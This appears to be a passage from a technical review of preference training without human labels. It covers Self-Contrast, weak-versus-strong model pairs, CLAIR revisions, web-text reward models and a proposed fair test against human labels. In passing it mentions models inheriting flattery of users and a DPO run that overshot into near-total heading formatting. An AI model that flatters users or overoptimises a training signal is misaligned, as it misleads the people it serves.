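| UltraChat | SPIN, SPACE, Self-Contrast | OpenAI's preference-trained models wrote the answers |
| Dolly | CPO | People wrote the answers, without comparing any |
| Wikipedia | CPO | Editors wrote and revised the text |

In the HH-RLHF experiments for Self-Contrast, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on 160,000 answers that people had chosen, then took the true continuations for contrastive training from the same data. Even without the rejected answers, this data still reflected human preferences. If answer quality is normally distributed and the rankings are accurate, the better of two answers averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of seven averages 1.35.

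The test on HH-RLHF was not independent of these preferences either. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the reward model that judged the answers, was trained on Nectar, which includes HH-RLHF data, so the judge and the training targets could reflect some of the same preferences. This overlap doesn't explain why Self-Contrast beat DPO, which also used the chosen answers, but it makes the high win rates weaker evidence of success without feedback.

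Human preferences also influenced UltraChat, though less obviously. No one picked its answers from a ranking, but OpenAI had used human feedback to train the models that wrote them. The answers' tone, level of detail and typical refusals reflect that training, and a model trained to imitate them picks up some of the same traits.

Liu and colleagues reply that good answers already exist, because developers need them for SFT anyway. Reusing them requires no new labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They classify methods by how much people must keep contributing during training, and say that this doesn't measure how much human knowledge went into the data and tools beforehand.

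The reply is good if the concern is cost and the old preferences still suit the new model's users. It is weaker if a developer wants the model to behave differently from the one that wrote the dataset's answers, to serve people the old raters did not represent, or to keep improving when it can already write better answers than those in the dataset. In those cases, the existing data may not contain the preferences the developer needs.

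One could measure how much the old labels contribute by rerunning Self-Contrast with a randomly chosen answer from each of Nectar's groups of seven as the true continuation, instead of the top-ranked one. If the gains stayed the same, the rankings would have mattered little. The SFT stage would need the same change, because otherwise the preferences would still influence the model through that stage.

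### A stronger model against a weaker one

Another way to rank two answers without asking anyone is to assume that the larger model wrote the better one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. For 271,000 prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. Neither was stronger overall than a model of Tülu's size trained on good preference data, and the smaller one was much weaker than Tülu.

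The usual preference data for Tülu came from much larger models, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The next table compares DPO on the two kinds of data.

| Training | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
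| Tülu's usual preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

The best weak pairs performed as well as the expensive ones. Geng and colleagues also applied the recipe to OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model, where it scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the model's usual preference data. They argue that training depends more on the difference in quality between two answers than on how good the better one is.

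This differs from SPIN and CPO, which assume that the winner is worth reproducing. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues used a model's own answers, which SPIN would treat as negatives, as the winners. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight tests before training and 64.3 after learning to prefer its own answers to those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. Reversing the preference lowered the score to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

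A simple model of classification helps explain why this can work. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal classifier, and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ the two teachers, all represented by vectors of length one. Then

$$\langle\theta_c-\theta_r,\theta^*\rangle=\langle\theta_c,\theta^*\rangle-\langle\theta_r,\theta^*\rangle,$$

which is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, however poor both are. Training in the direction of the difference therefore tends to help. The teachers' errors can still spoil it if they reinforce the student's own errors. Geng and colleagues prove that most pairs of teachers avoid this when there are many dimensions. But models from the same family may share faults, such as flattering the user, and a difference in size then provides little information about those faults.

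Training can overshoot when the pairs indicate a direction but no limit. In another experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with DPO on pairs in which three bold section headings were preferred to two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. No pair showed that more headings eventually become a nuisance. A rater comparing the new answers with the old ones would have noticed the excess immediately.

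Choosing the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of the best-performing pairs. Training on the same answers gave an average score of 63.4 with labels based on model size and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. This is a clean comparison because only the labels changed, but neither set of labels came from people. Most of the 11 tests also have fixed answers, so they leave out many of the choices on which people's preferences would differ.

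Some differences in model size helped, but Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during that training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than those of the model being trained, because training then lowers the probability of good behaviour.

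### Minimal revisions

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues produced the lightly revised answers they used as winners with a method they call contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). A stronger model corrects an answer from the model in training, so the losing answer contains a mistake that model actually made. A token-resampled negative is also nearly identical to the winner, but a program creates it by damaging a good text.

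These pairs worked better with APO-zero than answers written from scratch, but they still depend on the stronger model's judgement of what counts as an improvement. In the washing-machine example, that model could revise A to sound more like B or the reverse, depending on its instructions and training.

### A judge during pre-training

Tan and colleagues apply this kind of judgement to web text. They split each document into 128-token chunks. For each chunk, the model in training writes several continuations, and a stronger model rewrites the original. A judge scores the original, the rewrite and the continuations. Online DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring text to the lowest.

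The original can therefore lose. Tan and colleagues expect this to matter more later in training, since early rollouts are poor and usually lose to the original or the rewrite. When they continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its output beat that of ordinary pre-training in up to 86.3% of quality comparisons. In relative terms, factuality improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5%. When they trained from scratch, the quality win rate rose by 31.1 percentage points and safety by 14.4%.

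The judge gets its preferences from its own training and from written instructions. For quality, it is instructed to choose the more coherent continuation and, if both are coherent, the one that is more factual and otherwise better. Writing this instruction is much cheaper than collecting thousands of labels, but it means that somebody has put coherence first for everyone without asking users how they would make the trade-off.

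One of the judges also learned from artificial negatives. Tan and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model corrupt original continuations, then trained an eight-billion-parameter judge on about 75,000 examples to tell the originals from the corrupted versions. Before that training, the judge tended to favour continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context. Corrupted text can evidently help teach a model to judge coherence. The same larger model supplied the safety labels, and the researchers kept only examples on which eight of its judgements agreed.

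### Reward models without human labels

Self-generated negatives can also train a reward model, which then guides the language model. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split mathematical web text into openings and continuations. They trained reward models to score each opening's true continuation above the others in the batch, which served as negatives. A penalty on large scores kept the scale from drifting.

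Training on 11 million tokens of text raised the average RewardBench 2 score of a model built on Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7.7 points, its mathematics score by up to 16.1 and its safety score by 5.4. Cutting the text only at the ends of sentences reduced the average gain to 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues explain that their procedure for finding such cuts filled batches with unrelated passages, whereas unrestricted cuts kept more neighbouring chunks together and produced harder negatives.

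A more practical test then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. Each one scored a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, and training favoured the solutions with higher scores. The web-trained reward model here started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the untrained version had the same network but a random scoring layer.

| Source of reward | Llama-3B, MATH | Llama-3B, GSM8K | Llama-8B, MATH | Llama-8B, GSM8K |
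|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The web-trained reward model beat the untrained one in every column, but often only slightly. On MATH with the smaller language model, the untrained version produced a gain of 13.1 points, 86% of the 15.2 points gained with the web-trained version. The Skywork models were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the curation as a collaboration between people and AI, so a comparison with them does not test against purely human labels.

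The test also uses mathematics, where the better solution is usually the correct one and raters have little to disagree about. Fan and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback and apply it more widely, not as a replacement for it.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the result depends on the negatives. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen model that handles images and text. The preferred captions came from the web, and most of the negatives were the same captions with one fact changed, such as the colour of a fence. Negatives that were captions from other images taught the scorer only which topics go with which image. With those negatives alone, it was 99% accurate in training but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark.

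Li and colleagues also tried the arrangement closest to SPIN, using human captions as winners and the model's own captions for the same images as negatives. The resulting scorer was right on only 36% of benchmark pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When it chose among the model's captions, it consistently picked ones with more false details. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in author, length and style, which the scorer learned along with differences in fact. They trained a simple scorer, not a language model, so SPIN may not fail as badly. But the result is direct evidence that the text most like human writing is not always the text people prefer.

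Two of their scorers, trained on different halves of the altered captions, had nearly the same benchmark accuracy, 59.7% and 60.3%. But on pairs testing for false details they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, which reflects a difference in what they rewarded that the average did not show.

Judging the model's own output worked best in practice. A program checked sampled answers, including whether captions mentioned objects missing from the image, and Li and colleagues trained the scorer to prefer the correct answers. Choosing captions with this scorer cut the rate of such mistakes by 5.1 percentage points, even though the scorer's accuracy on one preference benchmark fell from 66.9% to 61.5%. The same program supplied the labels and measured the mistakes, so the gain covers only errors it can detect. A person or another model has to judge qualities that no program can check.

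Users of a deployed system provide such judgements for free. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, and reports that versions with four or eight billion parameters matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. This avoids paying for preference pairs but still uses feedback from people, who were asking for their own reasons. Users who say nothing contribute less, so the reward models may favour the preferences of more vocal users.

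### A fair test against human labels

A fair test would change only how training decides which text wins. Existing comparisons usually change something else as well.

| Comparison | The same in both | Main difference besides the label source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Contrast and DPO on UltraChat | Starting model and loss | Prompts and answers |
| Weak pairs and Tülu's usual data | Starting model and prompts | Models that wrote the answers |
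| Weak pairs, ordered by size or by GPT-4o | Starting model, prompts and answers | None, but no human labels |

*IsoVRBench* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video on pairs constructed by controlled interventions, and compares it with VideoReward, which has the same backbone, size and architecture but was trained on human labels. The model without human labels scored higher on one benchmark (60.1 to 56.3) and lower on three, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The two models were also trained on different videos, so the labels may not explain all of the difference. Human labels had a weakness too, because 74% to 78% of the preferences on existing benchmarks could be predicted just from knowing which of two generators made each video.

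*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) runs the same pipeline with and without human labels. In the version without them, a language model labels 4,000 examples, then a reward model trained on those examples labels the rest. This version was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate on moral judgements, close to the human-labelled version. This suggests that a model can recover widely shared judgements from the text it was trained on, but doesn't establish that it could recover the views of a group that disagrees with the majority.

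CPO's loss would allow a cleaner test on ordinary text, because any candidate can be the winner. For each prompt, the starting model would write four answers and the dataset would provide a fifth. The dataset's answer would always win in one run, while raters would choose the best of the same five answers in another. A control run would pick the winner at random to measure how much of any change comes from training in general. If raters chose the dataset's answer for 60% of prompts, the two main runs would have different winners on the other 40%, where the labels add information.

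The dataset's answers should be written by people without using a preference-trained model or a ranking, since otherwise preference labels would influence the run meant to exclude them. Every run should use the same number of prompts and updates, with equal effort spent on choosing $\beta$ and the learning rate. If one run gets new samples after each round, the others should too. Since written answers and labels both cost money, a second comparison at equal cost would also be useful.

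The final test should be of the language models' answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to score individual steps of reasoning without labels, finds that a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness. People who did not supply the training labels should judge the answers, seeing each pair of answers in random order. Reporting results separately for different groups of raters, for refusals and for prompts with poor references would show whether labels help where the argument predicts.

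With win rates near 50%, such a test needs about 2,200 independent judgements per model for a difference of three percentage points to reach two standard errors. Using the same prompts for every model would reduce that number, but repeating the training runs matters just as much and would make the test larger again.
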